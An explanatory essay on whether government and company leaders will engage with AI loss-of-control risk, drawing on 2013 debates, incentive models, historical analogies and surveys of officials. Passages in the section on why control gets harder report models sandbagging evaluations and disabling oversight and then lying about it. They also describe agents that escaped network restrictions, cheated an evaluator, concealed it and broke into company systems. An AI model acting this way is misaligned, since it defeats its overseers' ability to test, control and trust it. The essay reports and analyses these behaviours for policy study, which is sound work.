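# Will policymakers and technology company leaders engage with long-run AI control problems?

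## Who needs to understand AI, and what there is to understand

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some researchers fear that people would be unable to correct such systems or switch them off if something went wrong. Whether that happens depends on engineering, but also on a fairly small number of people in governments and companies who decide what gets built, how fast and under what rules. Well before current AI systems existed, people were arguing about how much such decision-makers understood of the danger and what they were likely to do about it.

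In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research organisation in California, asked whether the world could trust its elite decision-makers to handle the arrival of human-level AI, and whatever came after it, without special efforts by outsiders. By outsiders he meant people like the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that safety work had to start long before the technology arrived. Muehlhauser sketched, but did not endorse, a hopeful argument that visible warnings would prompt leaders to act in time. In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI* (2013), he shortened the question to "Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?" and answered "probably not", though he thought it worth more investigation.

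The question is vague in important ways. "Elites" could mean senators, chief executives or professors, who control different things. "Just fine" could mean that leaders notice the problem or that they solve it. We also need to say what there is to understand about AI before asking whether anyone understands it.

### How developers make an AI model

A conventional computer program is a list of instructions. When a payroll program gets somebody's tax wrong, a programmer can look for the faulty line and rewrite it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes the different way developers make today's leading AI systems. Each system is built around a model, a very large collection of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between layers of simple processing units.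 Developers feed the model examples of text, images or sound. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly better. This first stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, developers reward the outputs they like and penalise the ones they don't.

Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model will follow. Developers choose the data and the training objective, and the model's behaviour results from training. The objective is often a poor stand-in for what they want. For example, they may train a model to predict the next word in a text when they want a product that gives accurate help, and those two goals overlap only partly. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained systems on people's feedback about their answers.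 The systems got better at convincing people that their answers were right, but their accuracy did not improve.

A trained model is also hard to interpret. Anyone with access to the weights can see every number, but there are billions or trillions of them, and what the model has learned about any one thing is spread across many. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Their methods for studying a model's inner workings rely on large simplifications and can mislead careless users. Regulators in older safety-critical industries often require numerical assurance against failure, which nobody can yet provide for an AI model.

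Finally, developers can turn a model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and the controls of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, whose errors take effect only when a person acts on them, an agent may act on its own error before anyone sees it.

A policymaker who lacks these AI fundamentals will misread much of the debate. Suppose a chatbot gives a user advice on hiding a crime. Someone who thinks engineers write an AI's behaviour line by line would assume that an engineer put the advice there or that the company has a bug it could quickly delete. Someone who knows how training works would ask how the company tests for such behaviour and how reliable those tests are.

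However, policymakers can't look up some of what they don't know about AI. Bengio and colleagues report that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and test their most advanced models, especially those used only inside the company. They attribute much of this to what developers choose not to publish. A good briefing can teach a minister how training works, but it can't include information that a company hasn't disclosed.

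### Why control might get harder

The control problem is how to ensure that an AI system more capable than its makers keeps doing what they intend, and that they can still correct or stop it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, while superintelligence far exceeds people at nearly all of it.

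Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an important AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and they argue that three conditions must hold at the same time. The system must be able to undermine control, for instance by evading monitors and carrying out long plans. It must tend to use that ability. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so.

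Such a tendency could come from someone building or instructing a system to escape control, but the more common fear is that it arises by accident. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended. In one experiment, they trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. During training, nobody could have told whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach that spot, because both goals led to the same behaviour.

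There are several reasons to think that control gets harder as AI systems become more capable, even though, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the systems are generally becoming more reliable in everyday use. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are better at finding shortcuts that earn reward without doing the job. They are also harder to test. Models now regularly recognize test prompts as tests, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual on measures of capability after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. In another laboratory study, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Past some point, the people checking a system's work may also be unable to tell good work from bad. Meanwhile, businesses want to give more useful systems more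 access, and to do so sooner if their competitors are doing the same.

Most of that evidence comes from experiments researchers designed to elicit the behaviour, and the models typically failed in basic ways or got caught. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities loss of control would require. Agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. But their evidence predated December 2025, and they also reported that the length of tasks agents could manage alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

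*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes what agents did while OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. The agents got past network restrictions, passed messages between runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The UN General Assembly set up the Panel, which has 40 experts. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argued that the three conditions had now occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

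Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two assessments are less independent than they appear. The Panel also defines loss of control more loosely, as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if the loss is easy to reverse. A breach that engineers later stopped could therefore meet the Panel's definition but not the stricter one. The Panel gave no probability or date for anything worse. It held that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

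Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the Panel's reading. They argue that the system did what its makers built it to do, because a harmful shortcut is the logical route for agents given a fixed goal, no legitimate options and weak norms. They want to rely on liability law, and they think describing agents as "lying" shifts the blame from the company to the model.

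The two sides agree on more of the facts than this suggests. A fixed goal that rewards a harmful shortcut is more or less what alignment researchers mean by misalignment, and the Panel itself counts the neglect of basic cybersecurity among the lessons. They disagree about what comes next. If the cause was careless engineering, companies can fix the problem by engineering more carefully, and liability gives them a reason to. If the Panel is right to worry that future agents could understand safeguards and plan around them, the familiar kind of careful engineering will stop being enough at some point, and nobody knows where that point is.

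Experts are just as divided on the larger question. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. A minister can therefore understand the control problem and still think catastrophe unlikely, and a fair test of what leaders know has to allow for that.

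### Who decides what

Legislators can pass laws that require tests and incident reports, make companies liable for harm, or restrict what an AI agent may access in a power grid or a payment system. Few of them have time to master the subject, so they depend heavily on the staff who draft the bills and choose the witnesses. Ministers and senior officials run the agencies that would enforce such laws. They also fund research, buy AI for government and negotiate with other countries. But Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported a UN panel's finding that many countries lack the capacity to assess or shape advanced AI.

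The heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. They also know what went wrong in training and testing, which outsiders often do not. Their boards may be able to overrule or replace them. Competition limits their freedom, since a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. The heads of other companies, such as banks and electricity suppliers, decide whether to give an agent unrestricted access to their systems, which helps determine whether a misaligned agent has any opportunity to do damage.

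Researchers in AI, and in neighbouring disciplines such as cognitive science and control engineering, make few decisions directly, but they do choose what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, includes the assessment of loss-of-control risk. More importantly, everyone else asks researchers for advice. If researchers know little about the control problem, their advice on it will be equally uninformed.

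### Five steps of engagement

People who argue about whether leaders "engage" with AI risk often have different things in mind. It helps to separate them:

1. hearing of the problem
2. understanding it
3. taking a public position
4. acting
5. acting adequately

A person can pass one step and fail the next. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presents the statement as the work of a historic coalition. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. Few politicians signed,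 though the list in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* has the US congressman Ted Lieu and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, near the top.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei thereby passed the third step. Three years later, Bengio told the UN Security Council that the leading companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and excuse themselves by saying they are in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, 2026). The companies have taken some action. In 2025 alone, twelve of them published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Bengio's complaint concerns the fifth step, because he thinks their action falls well short.

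A signature is also poor evidence for the second step. The 2023 statement describes no mechanism, so a person could sign it while thinking about terrorists with engineered viruses and not about loss of control.

The steps also don't have to come in order. A legislator who agrees with Tucker and colleagues might vote for strict liability without having heard of superintelligence, and the law might still reduce the risk. Bengio is stricter. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying, "To act effectively, global policymakers must understand these systems." Both could be right, because people need no special knowledge of AI to apply an existing law to a careless company, but they surely need it to write a testing rule for models that can recognise a test.

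Each step has different evidence. Surveys can show whether officials and executives have heard of the problem, what they believe about it and, if the survey is good, whether they know the AI fundamentals. Surveys of researchers provide a comparison for those beliefs. People who brief legislators can observe closely whether understanding develops, but they see only those who agreed to a meeting, and they usually want something from them. Field experiments that randomly assign real legislators or officials to receive different information are the best evidence on what moves a person from one step to the next, though the changes they can detect tend to be small, such as opening a message or attending a session. Comparisons of advisory bodies help show where understanding could come from, but not whether anyone used those sources. Evidence for the third and fourth steps comes from the public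 record of speeches, bills, votes and company policies, though a speech reveals little about understanding, since an aide may have written it.

Adequacy is much harder to observe. No survey or vote can establish that a measure is enough, because that depends on the size of a risk that experts disagree about. Waiting for them to agree is also risky, because clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, as the UN panel warned in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026. In the meantime, observers can check only whether a rule was in force, whether a company followed its own policy, and how well both worked when something went wrong.

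## Arguments and historical comparisons about how leaders will respond

In 2013, Muehlhauser made a hopeful argument that breaks a vague question into claims people can dispute one at a time. He credited its structure to Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, who did not necessarily endorse the details.

### The argument for hope

The argument runs like this:

1. If visible warnings precede human-level AI, leaders will probably take safety measures.
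2. Visible warnings will probably precede it.
3. So leaders will probably take safety measures.
4. If leaders take safety measures, they will handle the arrival of AI just fine.

Muehlhauser listed several reasons why leaders might respond to warnings. Governments had taken effective measures against asteroids and were spending heavily on climate change. Information was becoming easier to get. Selfishness also seemed to be a reason to support AI safety, though it might not be a reason to cut emissions. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought this last point obviously false, because whoever is cautious gives up money, pride and the chance to be first, while everybody shares the danger, as with climate change.

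Warnings seemed likely because technical progress is usually gradual. New ideas tend to need years of adjustment before they work well, and performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly. Tests of human-level performance would come faster as AI improved, and researchers could chart systems' ability to improve themselves.

The claim that the measures would be enough had weaker support. The arguments for it were that leaders could find the best expert opinion with simple rules of thumb, such as looking for Nobel prizes, and that the AI designs that are easiest to build might have a tendency to act that is easy to adjust. Early AI systems might also help solve the safety problems of later ones, and it might be possible to overcome arms races. A minister who followed the Nobel rule today would find Hinton, who won the physics prize in 2024 and signed the extinction statement.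 But the rule is not much use when eminent scientists disagree, as they do about extinction.

Muehlhauser objected that leaders often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, as he thought they had with the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that no visible warning would come, and he expected that any safety measures leaders did take would probably be insufficient.

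He also pointed out that the argument is not deductively valid as stated. Two events can each be probable without it being probable that both happen. If a warning has a 70% chance of coming, and leaders have a 70% chance of acting on it, the chance of both is only 49%. The phrase "safety measures" is also ambiguous. Leaders who set up an advisory committee would have taken a safety measure, but that may fall far short of doing enough.

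Writing the argument as a product of probabilities makes both gaps easier to see:

P(warning) × P(measures, given a warning) × P(enough, given a warning and measures)

Muehlhauser puts the chance of a warning below 0.9. He gave no numbers for the other steps, so the ones here are illustrative. If leaders have a 0.8 chance of acting on a warning and their measures have a 0.7 chance of being enough, then each step seems likely, but the chance of all three is at most 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50.

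This somewhat understates the probability that things go well, because they might also go well for other reasons, such as AI turning out to be easy to control. If there is a 30% chance of a good outcome when leaders ignore a warning, and a 20% chance when no warning comes, the total rises from 0.50 to about 0.58.

The numbers are invented, but they show which disagreements matter most. Making a warning certain raises the product only from 0.50 to 0.56, while cutting the chance that the measures are enough from 0.7 to 0.4 lowers it to 0.29. If Muehlhauser was right that the measures will probably be insufficient, the product stays below 0.5 even if warnings and action are both certain. The 10% figure is therefore the least important of his objections. It is also dated, because the 2026 incidents that the UN panel described were visible warnings of a sort.

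Whether the measures are likely to be enough depends on how demanding the standard is. MIRI (2024) held in its communications strategy that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent future misaligned systems from destroying humanity. Almost anything a government is likely to do will fail by that standard. Someone who expects ordinary testing and liability rules to keep AI under control can be much more hopeful about the same governments.

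### Incentives, races and timing

People who have written about how leaders will respond disagree mostly about incentives. *Elites and AI* collects some of their opinions that Muehlhauser and his interns happened to come across.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was among the optimists. He expected it to become clear, perhaps years ahead, that human-level AI was coming, and expected governments and researchers to grow more concerned as it approached. He thought they would face slightly easier control problems, with slightly less at stake, before they faced a hard one. He also thought that while control remained unsatisfactory, developers would have about as much to gain from improving it as from making their systems more capable. He expected this incentive to grow as control got worse, and compared it to a control system in robotics, which corrects larger errors more strongly.

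Christiano's mechanism relies on commercial pressure, which corrects the failures that customers notice and care about. Some systems trained on people's feedback learned to be more convincing but no more accurate, and a developer who followed the market would have been pleased with them. The mechanism should therefore work well for correcting an agent that deletes the wrong files, but much less well for one that behaves properly only while someone is checking.

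Wei Dai, a cryptographer, expected a bad outcome even if AI advanced steadily and efforts to control it seemed to be making progress. He thought some system would eventually become intelligent enough to escape its constraints. Leaders might rush at the last minute to slow AI down and fund research on control, but probably too late to make a difference. A commenter on Muehlhauser's original post suggested that rewards and punishments, mutually beneficial trade and legal institutions could all work on an AI of roughly human intelligence but fail on a far more intelligent one. Leaders who had seen those methods work for years would have little reason to prepare anything else.

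Dai and Christiano could agree on nearly everything that happens beforehand, including the warnings and the public concern. They disagree about whether the control problems form a smooth series, in which solving one is good preparation for the next. If the problems do form such a series, leaders don't need much foresight. Otherwise, a long record of success is weak evidence about the case that matters, and leaders would have to act on an argument instead of experience. Christiano also did not think that incentives would settle everything. He argued in *Handling destructive technology* (2016) that solving AI control is worth doing but only delays the need for global coordination.

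Jonah Sinick, who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, put more trust in leaders. He argued that even people who care nothing about the far future have a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, because it would kill them. He thought that powerful people tend to be unusually rational and that information about the danger would keep improving. He was also impressed that only two nuclear weapons had been used in war, although the world had more than 10,000. He claimed that Manhattan Project scientists had done little to double-check whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and that people would check such risks more thoroughly in future.

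That last example is questionable because the formal report dates from August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, although commenters replied that the physicists had done the calculations before the first test and convinced themselves it was safe. Sinick expected only that leaders would handle AI risk as well as possible given human limitations and the technology's inherent risk. Leaders could do that and still lose control of AI. The appeal to self-interest has another weakness, because wanting to survive gives a person a reason to act only if acting will make a noticeable difference.

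James Miller, an economist at Smith College, was pessimistic. His first example is a race between the United States and China to build an obedient superhuman AI, which would let the winner end the other's project. Going faster raises a country's chance of winning but also the chance of destroying the world. Miller argued that both might rush even if they understood the danger and badly wanted an agreement. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

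Some invented numbers show when this happens. Suppose that if both countries go slowly, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the world has a 5% chance of destruction. If only one rushes, it finishes first 90% of the time and the risk is 15%. If both rush, the odds are even again and the risk is 25%. Each country values winning at 1, destruction at 0, and coming second in a world that survives at *s*. Against a slow rival, going slowly is worth 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*s*) and rushing is worth 0.85 × (0.9 + 0.1*s*). Rushing is better whenever *s* is below about 0.74, and the threshold is the same against a rival who rushes. If *s* is below that threshold for both countries, both will rush, and both will be worse off than if they had gone slowly.

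If leaders think that one country rushing creates a 50% risk of destroying the world, rather than 15%, then rushing past a slow rival is the worse choice unless coming second seems worse than the world's destruction. Each country would want to go slowly as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Leaders' choices therefore depend heavily on how large they believe the risk is, not only on whether they have heard of it. They also depend on trust between the countries, which better briefings on AI cannot create.

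Miller's other example, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), concerns investors in a company that tries to build AGI. The company can fail harmlessly, make its investors rich, or change the world so drastically that money loses its value, perhaps because everyone is dead. Investors have no financial reason to care about the last possibility, since no other investment would have done them any good either. For example, a company with a 10% chance of riches and a 90% chance of harmless failure might switch to a plan with the same 10% chance of riches, a 40% chance of harmless failure and a 50% chance of killing everybody. Among the outcomes in which money still matters, the chance of riches doubles from 10% to 20%, so the more dangerous plan is the better investment.

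In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (2013), Muehlhauser asked Miller why investors would not refuse to fund AGI companies. Miller compared investing in them to funding a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps also a monster that would destroy civilisation. Somebody else will pay for the digging, so one investor who stays away is no safer and gives up a share of the profit. A self-interested investor considers only how much their own money adds to the danger, which is close to nothing.

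The economist Robin Hanson accepted Miller's logic but found his assumptions extreme. Miller imagined a single company that builds the whole system in one go and succeeds before anybody can react, while Hanson expected an industry of firms each making small improvements to a small part. Hanson added that ambitious projects are more likely to come from privately held companies, most of which have a controlling shareholder, and that such an owner would probably think about outcomes in which money is worthless. Miller conceded that his analysis has no value if a sudden intelligence explosion is unlikely enough.

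He may have conceded too much. As Hanson's objection implies, a slower catastrophe gives governments time to intervene and share prices time to fall. But if nobody else steps in, an investor who believes their own refusal changes nothing has the same reason to ignore a slow catastrophe as a fast one.

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* (2025) that discussing superintelligence policy can have an effect only after companies have widely deployed AGI. Before then, AI will not matter enough to voters to make a large enough proposal viable, and nobody will know enough about the technology to design a good one. Specific proposals made too early have mostly turned out not to apply and have been easy for opponents to misrepresent. His argument assumes that years will pass between AGI and superintelligence, and he says it does not hold for anyone who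 expects a rapid intelligence explosion.

Leicht does not think that leaders will be well placed to respond to superintelligence. By then, AGI could have put large numbers of office workers out of a job, left countries without access to it poor or frightened enough to start a war, and overwhelmed slow bureaucracies. Warnings about superintelligence would have to compete with these problems for leaders' attention. Even a shock that prompted legislators to act might come too late for governments to build the capacity to respond. He therefore recommends working now on employment, fair access to AI between countries, and governments' capacity to understand the technology.

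Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argues more strongly for waiting. He finds it hard to see what could justify large efforts now when people will later know far more about powerful AI, and he compares such efforts to worrying about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. Leicht's position is more plausible, because a government can put off choosing a rule for superintelligence until it knows more, but it can't hire and train a competent regulator in a week. The strict version of Leicht's claim about timing is open to doubt, though, since members of the US Congress were already proposing laws on frontier AI in 2026.

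### Six criteria and five cases

All of these arguments make assumptions about how leaders behave under pressure, and history ought to be able to test some of them. MIRI asked Sinick to examine how policymakers had handled earlier problems that resembled AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that a good comparison would share with it:

1. AGI may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time.
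2. The world may have very little experience with it when it does.
3. A good outcome may require solving a difficult problem of global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may require a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit people all over the world.

Sinick judged climate change a poor comparison for AI, although people often cite it as proof that governments ignore distant dangers. His main reason was that the harm falls mostly on poor people in poor countries and not on policymakers. He put the typical loss for the poorest at around 20% of GDP a year, and found little scientific support for the idea that warming would cause human extinction. If leaders neglect a problem that mainly hurts other people, that is weak evidence of what they will do when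 they are in danger themselves.

Solar storms that damage satellites and power grids were too small a problem to be a close comparison. The highest damage estimate Sinick found was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion. Countries cooperated successfully to eradicate smallpox, but people had known the disease for millennia, and several countries had already eliminated it at home. Rich countries also stood to save money. The United States was spending about $100 million a year on routine smallpox vaccination in the late 1960s.

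The financial crisis was a better match, though not a close one. Financial crises happen fairly regularly, preventing this one would have required national rather than global coordination, and it threatened few lives. But it hurt most businesses and workers, including many people in power, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. Senior officials, including Larry Summers, dismissed the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. Some of the risks fell outside every agency's remit, so each agency could assume they were another's responsibility. Sinick, who relied mainly on one book by the economist Alan Blinder, judged the crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will deal successfully with AI risk.

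The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is more troubling, because the leaders involved might have died in a nuclear war and so had a strong personal reason to avoid one. Sinick found that they made many poor decisions before and during the crisis. He thought that even if the chance of all-out war was only about 1%, their handling of the crisis counts against trusting elites with AI. MIRI warned that this was a guess after a very brief look at the history.

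It is also hard to reconcile with the hope that Sinick drew from the nuclear record in *Elites and AI*. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but leaders sometimes took appalling risks during that time. The good outcome is therefore poor evidence that leaders who take such risks again will avoid disaster.

### The ozone treaty

MIRI's study barely examined the most encouraging case, the response to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Sinick had read 100 pages of a book about them. He thought policymakers might have solved this global problem surprisingly fast, but noted a debate about whether they had been fast enough. The main facts are familiar enough to score the 1987 Montreal Protocol against all six criteria.

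| Feature | How the ozone case compares | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable timing | Chemists predicted gradual damage in 1974, but the hole over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in 1985, was a surprise | Partial |
| Little experience | Industry had used CFCs for decades, but nobody had dealt with damage to the ozone layer before | Good |
| Global coordination | CFCs from any country harm the ozone layer everywhere, though a small number of companies made most of them | Good, but easier |
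| Careful work in advance | Governments needed years of atmospheric science and a framework agreement, but the basic remedy was simply to stop making CFCs | Partial |
| Personal incentives | More ultraviolet light raises everyone's risk of skin cancer, but only slightly and slowly for any one leader | Weak |
| Global stakes | Severe harm worldwide, though probably not human extinction | Good, but smaller |

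Ozone depletion is a closer match to AI control problems than the financial crisis is, and governments handled it well. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans by 1978, years before anyone had seen the ozone hole. Negotiators in Montreal agreed to cut CFC production by about half before scientists had settled what was causing the hole. Their success supports the claim that leaders act on visible warnings, and it is more impressive because the leaders' own lives were hardly at stake.

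The Montreal Protocol gives less support to the claim that measures to control AI will be enough. The cuts in CFC production agreed in 1987 were too small. Governments tightened them in 1990 and again in 1992, until rich countries were due to stop production almost entirely by 1996. Governments had time to strengthen a weak treaty because ozone loss is slow and easy to measure, and because the ozone layer recovers. If a loss of control over AI were irreversible, there might be no chance to strengthen the rules afterwards.

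The six criteria also omit the cost of the remedy, which may have mattered most. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs at a tolerable cost, and DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. The remedy for climate change costs far more, and governments have been much slower to adopt it. When Muehlhauser published his argument, one commenter asked whether AI would turn out to be like CFCs, carbon dioxide or hacking. That may be a better question than how many of the six criteria a case meets. Nobody yet has a cheap substitute for advanced AI that offers the same benefits without the risk.

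### Scientists who raised the alarm early

Nuclear weapons are still the usual comparison in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) came out of a roundtable there in February 2026 on what people working on AI could learn from the nuclear age. Some of the most relevant history is from before the first bomb, when one physicist tried to warn governments about a weapon that most of his colleagues thought was fantasy.

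In 1934 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction, eleven years before anyone built an atomic bomb. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the British War Office turned down his request to keep the patent secret. The Admiralty accepted it in 1936, after he explained that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study of Szilárd's efforts by Katja Grace, a MIRI researcher. She concluded that the patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, though she could not tell which of these Szilárd had intended.

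Szilárd's next campaign went somewhat better. In 1939 he persuaded some physicists to hold back results that might help Germany build a bomb. Then the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons released in fission, and its publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. The American physicist Henry Smyth suggests in his official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, that Joliot-Curie refused because of a letter that had gone to a journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Physicists continued to publish such results for about another year. Grace concluded that Szilárd had probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that it may not have mattered, since the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

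In 1939, Albert Einstein and Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt that a bomb was feasible. Their letter is the closest parallel to briefing a head of government on AI. Roosevelt understood it well enough to set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Of the five steps of engagement, Szilárd got a president as far as acting, but the action achieved little. He was also asking for a new weapon in the face of war, which is much easier to persuade a government to support than restraint.

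Scientists were no more successful when they later tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis's study of those attempts, which suggests that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it. Langosco is not fully convinced but accepts that outsiders need a good understanding of the institutions they hope to influence.

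The biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 had the advantage of making the decisions themselves. Three years earlier, Paul Berg's group at Stanford had joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. After a colleague raised concerns, Berg decided not to put the result into living bacteria. As the technique became easier, a committee under Berg called for a voluntary pause on some experiments, and scientists everywhere observed it. The Asilomar conference ended the pause and recommended safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health made these rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

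Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared the conference with efforts on AI safety, using a separate list of six features that make such efforts look unlikely to succeed. As with AI, the danger was fairly new and hard to assess, mistakes would have been too harmful to rely on trial and error, and most of the precautions would have been useless if the danger wasn't real. But many eminent biologists were worried and some of them led the response, while in 2015 AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. That difference has shrunk since Hinton and Bengio took up the cause. The other big difference was timing, because the biologists already had dangerous-looking experiments to do, and one organiser recalled that they spent little time on anything more than five years away.

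The dangers discussed at Asilomar turned out to be almost nonexistent, so the case doesn't show whether the precautions were enough. Grace imagines a dangerous organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month until better procedures halve the rate. If it causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by a month. Rules that work well against ordinary accidents could therefore be nearly useless against a loss of control that needs to happen only once.

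Asilomar is also a less reassuring model of self-regulation than its reputation suggests. Many of the scientists wanted to get back to their experiments and to keep legislators from writing the rules. Grace could not say whether they would have halted the whole field if it had looked dangerous but nobody could prove it. Company leaders who promise to pause if their systems become too risky would face the same conflict of interest, with much more money at stake.

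### What a few cases can show

These cases were not chosen at random. People remember disasters and famous successes, while dangers that officials dealt with quietly may leave little record. AI Impacts asked whether successful early action on speculative dangers is rare because people seldom try it or because it usually fails. Answering that would require a list of the failures and of the occasions when nobody tried. AI Impacts rated only four examples, all about nuclear weapons. Three of them involve Szilárd, so the four are closer to one independent case than four.

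Even a fair sample of this size would provide very little evidence about the odds. If leaders had handled three of five randomly drawn, perfect analogies well, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 15% to about 95%. Real analogies are imperfect, and the answer can depend on the criteria used to select them. If the criteria included the price of the remedy, for example, the ozone treaty would look much less like AI.

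Case studies are better at suggesting possibilities that nobody had thought of than at predicting how leaders will respond. Ord (2022) advises treating the development of the atomic bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. The uranium committee is a good example, since few people who hope to brief a president consider the risk that the president will agree with them but only appoint a committee.

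A single case can also refute a sweeping claim. The ozone treaty shows that governments sometimes act on a global danger before the science is settled. If Sinick's reading of the Cuban missile crisis is right, leaders can be reckless even when their own lives are at stake.

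## Surveys of public officials and company leaders

Historical cases can suggest how leaders might respond to a danger once they recognise it, but surveys are needed to find out how many of today's leaders recognise the AI control problem. Academics, campaigners and consultancies have surveyed town councillors, legislators, chief executives and company directors about AI. The answers bear mainly on the first two steps of engagement, hearing of the problem and understanding it. But most of the questions are about AI in general, and a politician can be very worried about AI without having heard of the control problem.

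### Local officials in the United States

The most careful of these surveys covers local officials, who have almost no say over frontier AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials of US counties, towns and townships in the spring of 2022 and again in May and June 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls local politicians for researchers, drew a new random sample for each wave from places with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in the first wave and 504 in the second. Respondents were typically in their sixties and represented small places, and 57% were Republicans. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on catastrophic risks from AI among other causes, paid for the survey.

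Over the two waves together, 30% of officials agreed that they would feel "adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position, and 52% disagreed (the paper also gives the second figure as 54%). This is less alarming given that 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face any decisions about AI in the next few years, and so had little reason to study it. Local officials still have some influence on those who will make such decisions. Hatz and colleagues give the example of Seattle, whose AI guidelines influenced Washington state law.

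The officials were fairly pessimistic about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050. Most expected more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%), more political polarisation (59%), a higher chance of war between great powers (56%) and a weaker US democracy (53%). But 62% expected more innovation. Better-educated officials worried more about surveillance and less about war.

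Hatz and colleagues asked these officials about 17 possible effects of AI, none of which was people losing control of an AI system. On the most closely related question, 72% thought that regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair" would benefit the country. Officials might have agreed because of concerns about biased hiring software, unreliable driverless buses or superintelligence, and their answers would not show which.

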